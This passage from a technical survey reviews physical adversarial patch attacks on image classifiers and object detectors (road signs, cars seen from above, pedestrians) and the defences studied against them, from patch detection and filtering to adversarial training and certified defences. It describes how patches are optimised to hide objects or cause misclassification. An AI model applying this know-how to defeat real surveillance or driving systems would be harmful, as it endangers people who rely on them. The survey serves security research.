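Poor focus or movement spreads each point of the pattern over several pixels, and the camera's sensor adds random noise, especially in dim light. The camera then fills in missing colour values and compresses the image, which removes more of the fine detail, and white balance can shift the pattern's colours. Cameras differ in these steps, and Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, who found that such differences can strongly affect whether an attack works.

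### Testing patches in reconstructed scenes

Photographing a patch from every distance and angle takes a lot of work. Pasting it into existing pictures is quick but doesn't account for the surface it is supposed to be on. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) instead puts the patch into a 3D model of a real place.

They build the model from photographs taken from many sides, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A computer can then render the scene from new viewpoints. They choose one view, called the anchor view, and run an existing attack to produce a patch for it. Moving this flat patch into the model is the difficult step, because a single picture does not show how deep in the scene it should sit. A pattern floating in front of a road sign could look right only from the anchor view.

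To prevent this, AdvScene recolours the blobs that already form the surface, without moving them, and adds new ones to reproduce the fine pattern. It fits a plane to the front of the object, places the new blobs on it and limits how far they can drift. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until the anchor view matches the attacked picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it. A penalty discourages changes in other views except where the patch should appear. Yuan and Zhang can then render the scene from many positions and run the classifier on each image. They use the term "operational envelope" for the set of conditions in which the patch's attack succeeds.

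They checked the method in seven real scenes, each with one target: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached printed patches to the objects and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the AdvScene model from there. For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to match the viewpoint and pasted it onto a clean rendering. The classifier was a vision transformer, and the attacks were targeted.

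The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, 45.96% of the AdvScene images and 51.72% of the flat-pasted ones. Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference from the photographs, which gives 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for flat pasting. These figures compare overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The breakdown by distance and angle shows much larger errors:

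| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in photographs | AdvScene | Flat pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
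| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

AdvScene is closer to the photographs than flat pasting in five of the eight rows. Beyond 3 m, it overestimates the attack by about 15 to 17 percentage points, and flat pasting is closer. Yuan and Zhang think that errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position matter more when the object is small, and they base their later conclusions on shorter distances.

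Flat pasting is least accurate at close range and steep angles, where it predicts 60% success but the printed patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the pasted patch keeping too much of its front-facing appearance. A patch on a real object narrows, distorts and may partly turn out of sight, so the classifier receives less of the pattern. Perspective distortion is also strongest at close range, which is consistent with their explanation. But a steep angle alone cannot explain the failures, since printed patches had their highest success rate at more than 45° when the camera was 1 to 3 m away. The team used only seven objects, so some of the difference between rows may come from which ones they photographed at each distance.

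Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene on 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data. They varied nine camera settings, such as distance, direction and zoom, and rendered 2,457 views per scene. By default the patch was 20% of the size of the target object. On CO3D they tested targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers and attacks that hide an object from a detector, but on Waymo they tested only hiding. For hiding and untargeted attacks they subtracted the failures that also occurred without a patch, because awkward views can cause mistakes on their own.

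Targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and became much less successful as the camera turned, moved away or zoomed out. Rotating the camera about its own axis mattered less because it barely changes the patch's size or shape in the picture. Untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range but also weakened away from the anchor view. In the driving scenes, the range was lopsided because the car passes a roadside sign on one side. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

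In a separate CO3D test, a targeted patch moved to another scene with the same kind of object succeeded hardly more often than no patch. But the team had optimised each patch from a single view, and a universal patch like Brown and colleagues' should depend less on one scene.

In these tests, patches optimised without random transformations worked almost nowhere except close to the anchor view. Adding changes of position, size and perspective helped the attacker most, while adding only blur, noise and compression did almost nothing. The printability penalty made little difference, but renderings are a poor test of it because they can include colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

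### Patches on cars, seen from above

Woo and Lee study patches that hide cars from an overhead detector, YOLOv3. They compare a patch on the roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and strips on only two sides. In digital tests on pictures of a street, the three strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 85.51% on average. The roof patch lowered it by 72.59% and the two strips by 67.43%. Random patterns lowered it by 29.06% on the roof and 20.65% in the three strips.

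Once printed, the roof patch did better than the strips. Woo and Lee's results for the printed designs exactly match those in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which they cite in the table, so both papers report the same field test. Du and colleagues printed roof patches of 1,189 by 841 mm and strips of 3.2 m by 20 cm. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, at a height of 40 m, and from a drone at 60 m.

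On two cars parked in the sun on the street, the roof patch lowered the grey car's score by 75% and the white car's by 71%, while the strips lowered them by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on lining up with the car, so small errors in placement, partial occlusion or a change of viewpoint can make them less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by deliberately misplacing the strips.

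The digital ranking also depends on the measure. The detector's mean average precision was 56.22% without patches, 7.46% with the three strips and 5.98% with the roof patch. The roof patch was already slightly more effective than the strips by this measure before printing, so the reversal applies only to the objectness score.

A larger problem is that Du and colleagues compared patched cars with bare cars and did not print a random pattern as a control. In their digital pictures of the car park, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 51%. The printed, optimised patches in the car park lowered it by 25%, 49% and 79% on the three cars, so on two of them any large sheet might have worked as well. The evidence from the street is better, because the printed roof patches there lowered the score by 66 to 80%, much more than the 29% for a random pattern in the digital test.

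Shrestha and colleagues do include controls of equal size. In simulation, their two optimised patches hid vehicles from RetinaNet, a detector used in the optimisation, in 5.3% and 5.1% of cases, compared with 3.4% for an unoptimised decal. They also printed small decals, put them on model cars and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances, so that the decals covered as many pixels as full-size ones would. None of the attacks succeeded, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate expected from the simulation. The upper limit was 13.3%, which at 95% confidence corresponds to 21 trials without a success. A patch that works 12.1% of the time would fail all 21 trials in about one in fifteen such tests.

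### Printed tests at closer range

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the adversarial pattern in a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, from straight ahead and from 15° to either side. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier they had optimised it for and in 43.3 to 51.7% on three others. All four classifiers read prints of the unaltered signs correctly, so poor photographs do not explain the errors. But the test favoured the attacker, because the team chose the examples that had carried over best between models in digital tests, cropped the photographs to the sign, and printed the whole sign instead of sticking a ring onto a real one.

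In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear a 24 by 24 cm patch. The volunteers stood 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30° to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. The paper reports high success rates, particularly from the front and at 1 to 1.5 m. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The paper describes 1.5 m as far range for surveillance, but many street and ceiling cameras are much further from the people they film.

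MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed a printed patch on a bottle from 40 to 50 cm, at angles of up to 10°. The detector YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair in one of the two conditions and a television monitor in the other. When they put the patch on two other bottles and photographed them from 54 cm, the detector misplaced the bounding box but still recognised a bottle, with confidence scores of 0.41 and 0.81. This pilot shows that the attack can still work after the patch is printed and photographed, but it is too small to show how often.

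Bagley and colleagues tested longer distances, from 2 to 9 m, and angles of up to 45° sideways and 20° up or down. They showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which let them swap patches without moving anything but meant that this test did not include printing. The patches generally became less effective with distance, though the results were erratic, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. On real people, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tested. They also tried the patches on detectors they had not optimised them for, and found the physical results too poor to report.

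### How practical is the threat?

Du and colleagues conclude that physical attacks on overhead detectors are a realistic threat. The best evidence is that their roof patches lowered the detector's score for moving cars as well as parked ones, in sun and in shade. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports consistently high success rates for printed patches in real scenes. The attacker needs only a printer and somewhere to put the patch, and sometimes a single missed detection is enough. If the camera is fixed, as at a building entrance, the attacker can also plan for one distance and angle.

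Other researchers consider the attacks fragile. Shrestha and colleagues cite a study by Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for use against overhead detectors. Hartnett's team found the attack much harder than under earlier test conditions and concluded that the real threat may be lower than previous work suggested. Bagley and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues titled *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*. AdvScene's results support this view for moving cameras. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches, so if a patch works at only some of them, the car still has many chances to read the sign correctly.

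Much of the disagreement arises because each side assumes different conditions. Printed patches often work when the attacker knows the model and the camera is close and roughly in front. They work much less reliably on an unfamiliar model or from a changing viewpoint. The title of the 2017 paper is too reassuring for a fixed camera running a publicly available detector. For cars, the risk also depends on the rest of the system. Yuan and Zhang tested models that process single images, while many driving systems combine images over time or add radar and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Research teams made all the printed patches described here and tested them on their own signs, cars and volunteers, so we cannot tell from these results how often anyone uses patches in real attacks.

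## Can a patch be detected, removed or trained against?

Camera operators cannot control what others print, but they can change the software that reads the image. They can have it find the patch and cover or repaint it, or weaken the pattern by filtering the image or the tokens inside a vision transformer (the vectors that represent its tiles). They can also use adversarial training, which trains the model on images that carry freshly optimised patches. None of these methods comes with a proof, so the evidence for them comes from tests. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence. An attack designed against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

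### Two early defences and how they failed

Two defences from 2018 use gradients of different kinds. Digital watermarking, by Hayes, computes a saliency map, which measures how strongly the classifier's loss responds to each pixel, and masks areas where many pixels have a large effect. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) instead measures how sharply the image changes from one pixel to the next, because optimised patches tend to be rough. It then darkens the pixels where the change is largest:

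$$\hat{x} = x * (1 - \lambda\, g(x))$$

Here $g(x)$ is the local change, rescaled and set to zero where it is small, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and $g = 0.75$ drops to 0.2, and a pixel in a smooth area keeps its value.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods on ImageNet classifiers with one square patch per image. It largely reproduced the published results, then repeated the attack with the patch optimised against the defence. The table shows accuracy under attack.

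| Patch width | Gradient smoothing, attacker unaware | Gradient smoothing, attacker aware | Watermarking, attacker unaware | Watermarking, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The smallest patch covered about 2% of the image, and the attacker could only place it in a corner. Some steps in these defences have no usable gradient, but the attack still worked with a crude approximation.

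Both defences look for features that a patch need not have. The total variation penalty that attackers add for printing already makes patches smoother. As for saliency, Karmon and colleagues had found that the strongest gradients in Inception v3 rarely lay on the patch. Digital watermarking also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images, by 12% according to Chiang and colleagues and by 22.8% according to *Local Gradients Smoothing*.

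### Detecting a patch and removing it

Many later detectors still compare a measurement with a threshold. The measurement may be the entropy of a small window, which is high when pixel values vary widely, or the strength of the network's activations. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, argue that any single threshold is brittle because an attacker can adapt the patch to look normal at that threshold. Their detector instead uses how the measurements change as the threshold moves.

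SpaNN takes the output of an early layer of the CNN it protects, usually the first, and adds up the channels to get one map of activation strength. It makes 20 black and white copies of this map, each marking the positions above a different threshold, from zero to 95% of the strongest activation. In each copy, a clustering algorithm groups adjacent marked positions and discards very small groups. SpaNN records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in the same cluster and how much that distance varies. This gives four curves of 20 points each. A patch tends to produce a dense region of strong activation, so the curves of a patched image differ from those of a clean one. A small neural network, trained on curves from clean and patched images, turns the curves into a score between 0 and 1.

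Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on images with a single patch and tested it on images with one, two or four. On ImageNet, each patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker optimised the patches for each image without accounting for SpaNN. The table shows how often each detector correctly labelled images as clean or attacked, counting only attacks that had fooled the ResNet-50 classifier.

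| Patches | SpaNN | NAPGuard | Jedi | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 69.8% | 89.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 75.8% | 83.0% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 88.7% | 80.0% | 57.8% |

NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches, and Jedi looks for regions of high entropy. Themis covers one suspicious region at a time and raises an alarm if the label changes. This works very well for a single patch, but if there are two, the uncovered one can keep the label wrong. SpaNN does not use the label, so it also detects attacks that fail to change it. For single patches that had not changed the label, SpaNN was right 96.4% of the time and Jedi 49.8%, no better than chance.

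A detector with 97% accuracy can still raise many false alarms. If SpaNN's errors on single patches were evenly split between missed patches and false alarms, it would flag about 3.3% of clean images. If one image in 10,000 contained a patch, there would be more than 300 false alarms for each correct one.

The team tested an adaptive attack only on a person detector, YOLOv2, with a single patch that filled 20% of each person's bounding box. The attacker optimised the patch both to hide people and to lower SpaNN's score. As the attacker put more weight on evading SpaNN, the patches' success at hiding people fell faster than SpaNN's success at detecting the patches. This is encouraging, but the team did not test an adaptive attack on ImageNet.

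SpaNN's running time grows with the number of thresholds, not the number of patches, and it was almost as accurate with ten thresholds as with 20. But SpaNN only detects an attack. Other software has to remove the patch to recover the right answer, and doing so can damage the image. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) argues that smoothing often removes evidence for the true class, and proposes repainting the region instead. Repainting requires guessing what was behind the patch. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of vision-language models that read infrared images, the attack succeeded 94.33% of the time without a defence, and 24.67% of the time even when the repair software was given the patch's location.

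### Filtering pixels and tokens

A median filter replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks while keeping edges fairly sharp. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, adapt this idea to patches. For each pixel $i$, their filter considers windows $W_s(i)$ of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. For each window width $s$, it finds the colour with the smallest weighted distance to the colours $x_j$ in the window:

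$$\hat{x}_i^{(s)} = \operatorname{argmin}_z \sum_{j \in W_s(i)} w_{ij}\, \|z - x_j\|$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for pixels that are close to $i$, have a similar colour or lie where the network's attention is high. The filter then averages the three results, giving the most influence to the window whose pixels differ least from its result.

After filtering, the software makes many copies of the image and hides all but one strip or block in each. A vision transformer classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the final one. A small patch is visible in only some of the copies, so it can affect only some of the labels. This voting step comes from Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defence that has no filter.

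The filter can smooth the pattern in the middle of a patch, but it cannot use the background there. A patch that covers 1% of a 224 by 224 image is about 22 pixels wide, and for roughly half of its pixels even the largest window contains only patch pixels. The filter's weights may even help preserve the patch, because they are higher for similar colours and for places that attract attention, as patches often do. Much of the protection must therefore come from the voting.

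Khanal and colleagues tested up to four patches, made with the LaVAN method and placed in the corners of ImageNet pictures:

| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust accuracy | Smoothed-ViT, robust accuracy | Filtered-ViT, clean accuracy | Smoothed-ViT, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Two of 1% | 51.9% | 42.5% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 79.8% | 63.3% |
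| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 64.7% |

The filter adds 9 to 15 percentage points of robust accuracy when the patches are small, but only 1.4 points when a single patch covers 4%. This fits the point about window size, since a larger patch has more pixels that the filter cannot compare with the background.

Clean accuracy falls from 85.1% to 67.5% across the rows, although it should be the same in every row because clean images have no patches. Khanal and colleagues do not explain the drop. They count an image towards robust accuracy only if the true label wins the vote by a certain margin. That margin comes from a proof about a single patch without the filter, which they do not extend to their own system. The 46.3% is therefore not a guarantee, and it is hard to compare with accuracies that others measure directly under attack. They also report no attack designed against the filter.

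Filtered-ViT also made fewer errors than an ordinary vision transformer on two medical images with natural flaws. The ordinary model mistook a pacemaker in a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. For a dark artefact in a brain scan, the error rate fell from 85% to 58%. Two images are too few to show how well the filter would work in a hospital.

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, filter tokens instead of pixels. They convert each token into a probability distribution $p$ with a softmax and compare it with $q$, the average distribution at the same position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

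$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(q)$$

$H$ is entropy, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. STRAP-ViT picks the tokens with the highest divergence, usually two to eight of the 196, and applies a random combination of operations to them, such as capping their size or shrinking them. The rest of the network is unchanged and needs no retraining.

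A single 40 by 40 pixel patch made with Brown and colleagues' method lowered the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 80.5% to 3.6%. The defence STRAP-ViT raised it to 78.8%, and accuracy on clean images with the defence was 80.1%. The attacker did not take the defence into account. The results for several patches are less reliable, because all the accuracies for two, three and four patches are identical to those for single patches from a different attack, which looks like a copying error. With five patches of 25 by 25 pixels, STRAP-ViT raised accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%.

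Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, and report that it lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. They kept the patch's divergence at or below the highest value in the clean image. A real attacker does not have to meet such a strict limit, so a better attack could do more damage.

### Training on fresh patches

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and correcting it. Written with the patch equation, the aim is

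$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{p} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta((1-m) * x + m * p),\, y\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss. The inner step looks for a patch that harms the current model, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. The patches have to be fresh because the model keeps changing.

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) used adversarial training on classifiers of small photographs and traffic signs, and searched for the most damaging places to put the patches. The classifiers became much more robust without losing accuracy on clean images. Training an object detector this way takes more computation, because a picture may contain many objects and each needs its own search.

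*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector against patches with less computation. For about half of the objects in each training picture, it places a square patch at a random position in the object's box. In a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 where the detector's loss has the strongest gradient. It also faintly changes the whole picture, by at most 4/255 per value. One backward pass then gives the gradients for both strengthening the attack and updating the detector's weights. PBCAT uses each batch of pictures eight times in a row, so the attack can build up over several steps.

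Li and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN this way and tested it on pictures of people, with one patch on each person. The attacker made the patches using the method from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* and optimised them against each defended detector. Average precision, the version of mAP for a single class, was 37.3% without a defence and 77.6% with PBCAT. Jedi, the best of ten defences without adversarial training, reached 64.4%. In a separate test on 80 kinds of object, with patches covering 1 to 5% of each object's box, PBCAT raised mAP from 18.4% to 37.8%.

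Training on patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4%, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the faint changes to the whole picture raised this to 72.8%, and choosing the small squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%. Li and colleagues think the faint changes keep the detector from adapting too narrowly to the training patches. The benefit depends on the detector. PBCAT raised average precision from 2.4% to 56.3% on DN-DETR, a transformer, but only from 53.9% to 58.0% on the CNN-based FCOS.

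On clean pictures of people, average precision fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with faint changes alone. Neither time includes the starting network's earlier adversarial training on ImageNet, which others had done.

In the infrared study, researchers fine-tuned the model on pictures that all carried versions of one known patch, without adding fresh patches. That patch's success rate fell from 94.33% to 15.33%, but a new patch optimised against the fine-tuned model succeeded 78.00% of the time.

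In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training with masking. Their method measures how much detail an image has at several scales, blurs areas with unusually strong detail and passes the result to a Faster R-CNN trained on images with faint adversarial changes throughout. They tried three kinds of adaptive attack and used the most damaging result. With one patch per person, average precision was 55.5% with training alone, 58.8% with masking alone and 88.0% with both. A T-shirt patch that covered a larger area reduced the combined defence's average precision to 62.0%.

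They argue that the two parts complement each other, because a pattern with little detail must also be a small change to the pixels, which the training covers. But they prove only the converse, that a small change to the pixels produces little detail. A large area of a single colour, for example, has no detail inside it but can still differ greatly from the pixels it covers. The support for combining the two parts therefore comes from the measured results.

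Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy more than it did in PBCAT. When the same team trained the detector YOLOv8 adversarially, they replaced its main network because the original lost too much clean accuracy. Even with the replacement, the trained detector reached only 66.3% on clean pictures of people.

### A common test for object detectors

Research teams usually test their own defences on patches, detectors and settings they choose themselves. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compares 11 defences on the same tests. The team used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted them into pictures to produce 94,000 test images. In the main test, the attacker knew the detector but not the defence, and tried to hide people from the detector.

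Without a defence, average precision was 30.7% across all detectors. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76%. NutNet flags regions that are unusual according to a generative model, and PAD uses a large segmentation model. Gradient smoothing ranked fourth at 71.6%, although Chiang and colleagues had broken it five years earlier. Results were much worse for some combinations of detector and attack, with lows of 55.8% for NutNet, 41.0% for PAD and 6.4% for Z-Mask, which looks for unusually strong activations.

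A defence that finds patches precisely does not necessarily protect the detector best. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. PAD often marked too much of the picture. With printed patches, it did worse than many of the other defences because it mistook people for patches and masked them. It also took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video. Once a defence had found a patch, filling the area with black generally worked.

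Most of the defences improved results only slightly against patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such patches are hard to defend against because they differ statistically from the patches the defences were built for. They may be right, but the natural-looking patches also did much less harm when no defence was used. Detectors' average precision was then over 70% under the two natural-looking attacks and 34% under a standard patch. Even with defences, detectors mostly did better against the natural-looking patches.

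Zheng and colleagues then designed attacks against the individual defences, many of which could be bypassed this way. Comparing their results with Li and colleagues' shows the size of the effect more clearly. Both teams tested Faster R-CNN on pictures of people, but in those tests only Li and colleagues adapted the patches to each defence. The teams used different sets of attacks, so small differences between their results mean little.

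| Defence | Average precision, attacker unaware (Zheng and colleagues) | Average precision, attacker aware (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| Gradient smoothing | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| SAC (learned patch outlines) | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |

The two defences that looked best against an unaware attacker lost the most, and gradient smoothing ended up below the undefended detector.

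In Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests, PAD was largely unaffected. They attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. They give a similar reason for the relative resistance of DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator. This is a weak reason to trust either defence, because digital watermarking also lacked a usable gradient and a simple approximation was enough to break it.

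Their explanation for Jedi and Z-Mask is more convincing. These defences look for high entropy and strong activations, and a patch that avoids these features also loses much of its effect. Jedi's small drop in the table is consistent with this. But Jedi's advantage did not extend to clothing covered all over with an adversarial pattern. Against two such attacks, Li and colleagues measured average precisions of 2.3% and 0.7% with Jedi, compared with 60.2% and 56.4% with PBCAT.

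## What can be proved about a classifier's resistance to patches?

A defence that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger attack, as gradient smoothing did. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular test image, no patch within the threat model can make the output wrong. The proof covers every patch position and every choice of pixel values, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

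Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. If $g$ is the defended classifier and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of all images that the attacker can make from $x$, then

$$A_{\text{cert}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\text{a proof shows that } g(x') = y \text{ for all } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)]$$

This is only a lower bound, because the conditions in these proofs are stricter than necessary. If the proof fails for an image, a successful attack may or may not exist.

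Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches in the same 2020 paper that broke gradient smoothing. The defence calculates, layer by layer, how much each layer's outputs could change if the patch's pixels took any values. Training a network this way takes so much computation that the method only suits small networks and small images. On CIFAR-10, it certified 30.3% of images against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. Later defences instead classify many partial views of the image, chosen so that a patch can appear in only some of them.

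### Votes from narrow strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, introduced the vote over strips that Smoothed-ViT later adopted. They trained a network to classify an image from a single narrow vertical strip, with the rest blanked out, and combined its predictions for every possible strip by vote. A patch can change only the predictions for the strips it touches.

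Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and each strip is 4 pixels wide. Strips that run off one edge continue at the other, so there are 32 of them. A patch 5 pixels wide that covers columns 10 to 14 touches the 8 strips that start in columns 7 to 14. In general, a patch of width $a$ touches at most $a + b - 1$ strips of width $b$.

In the worst case, all 8 strips used to vote for the right class and now vote for the same rival. The right class loses 8 votes and the rival gains 8, so the lead shrinks by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe:

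$$n_y - \max_{k \neq y} n_k > 2(a + b - 1)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of votes for class $k$, and $y$ is the right class. A patch could turn a lead of exactly 16 into a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower index, so that lead is safe only if the right class has the lower index. If every strip casts one vote and there is only one rival, the right class needs at least 25 of the 32 votes to be safe without relying on the tie-break.

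Wider strips show more of the object, but the patch touches more of them. With strips 13 pixels wide, it would touch 17 of the 32, and even a unanimous vote would not guarantee the right result. Narrow strips often show nothing useful, so the network may abstain, which reduces the right class's lead less than a vote for a rival would.

The method is called "derandomized" because earlier methods classified random selections of pixels. On small pictures of handwritten digits, one such method did best with 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose them, so it had to rely on a sample, and its guarantee held only with a certain probability. With 32 strips, the computer can try them all. Keeping the visible pixels together also helps to avoid the patch. In Levine and Feizi's example, four scattered pixels of an 8 by 8 image have a 46% chance of including part of a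 3 by 3 patch, while a 2 by 2 block has a 25% chance.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified 57.6% of images against a 5 by 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The results were much worse on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are hard to tell apart from one strip at a time, even without an attack. There, the method certified 13.9% of images against a 42 by 42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

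### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser hides a small square of the image and shows the classifier everything else, so it can use any ordinary, accurate classifier. It requires a covering mask set, in which at least one mask fully hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

For the same 32-pixel image and 5-pixel patch, masks that start 5 pixels apart must each be 9 pixels wide. The first mask covers columns 0 to 8 and hides any patch that starts in columns 0 to 4. A patch that starts in column 5 extends past it, but the second mask, which covers columns 5 to 13, hides that patch. For a patch $a$ pixels wide, masks that start $d$ pixels apart must be $a + d - 1$ pixels wide. Here the masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, with a shorter last step so that the final mask ends at the edge of the image. The same six positions apply vertically,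 which gives 36 masks. Each hides 81 of the 1,024 pixels, or about 8%.

PatchCleanser first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If they don't, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all the results match the first mask's minority label, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If no minority label passes this check, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

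The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under each of the 36 masks alone and under each of the 630 pairs of different masks. The classifier therefore has to get 666 predictions right.

Suppose a clean image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch to it. Let A be a mask that hides the patch. With A in place, the patched image is identical to the clean one, because the two differ only under the mask. PatchCleanser can reach its output in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong label:

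1. *All first-round labels agree.* Under mask A, the classifier sees part of the clean image and gives the right label. If all 36 labels agree, they must agree on that one.
2. *A minority label passes the check.* Suppose some mask B gives a wrong label. When PatchCleanser adds A as the second mask, the patch disappears and the classifier gives the right label. The results therefore don't all match B's wrong label, and it fails the check.
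3. *The most common label becomes the output.* If this label were wrong, the right label from mask A would be in the minority. The patch is already hidden under A, so every second mask also gives the right label, and A's label passes the check. PatchCleanser would then have stopped with the right answer before this point.

The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the classifier works, so Xiang and colleagues didn't need to test any attacks to measure certified accuracy. They checked the 666 predictions on each clean test image.

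A single round of masks would show that the labels disagree, but not which one is correct. That is enough for the weaker task of detecting an attack. An earlier defence called Minority Reports raises an alarm whenever the labels disagree. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask, an attacker can cause an alarm but not a wrong label. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3% of images in this sense against a 2% patch. The drawback is that an attacker can trigger the alarm every time, leaving a driverless car, for example, without a label.

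### Certified accuracy since 2022

In 2022, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and certified 62.1% of the images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The same transformer reached 84.8% clean accuracy without a defence. The best earlier certified defence in the comparison, PatchGuard, reached 54.6% clean accuracy and certified 26.0% of images.

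Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the object, so PatchCleanser can certify fewer images. It certified 46.1% of images against a patch covering 8% of the image (64 by 64 pixels) and 20.5% against one covering 25% (112 by 112 pixels). Brown and colleagues' universal patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work reliably, so PatchCleanser can certify fewer than half of the images against a patch of that size.

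PatchCleanser is also slow, since it runs the whole network many times. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by dividing the network in two. The first part processes the image once, in separate regions, so that a patch can affect only the features of the regions it touches. PATCHCURE then applies the double masking to these features, so only the second part has to run many times.

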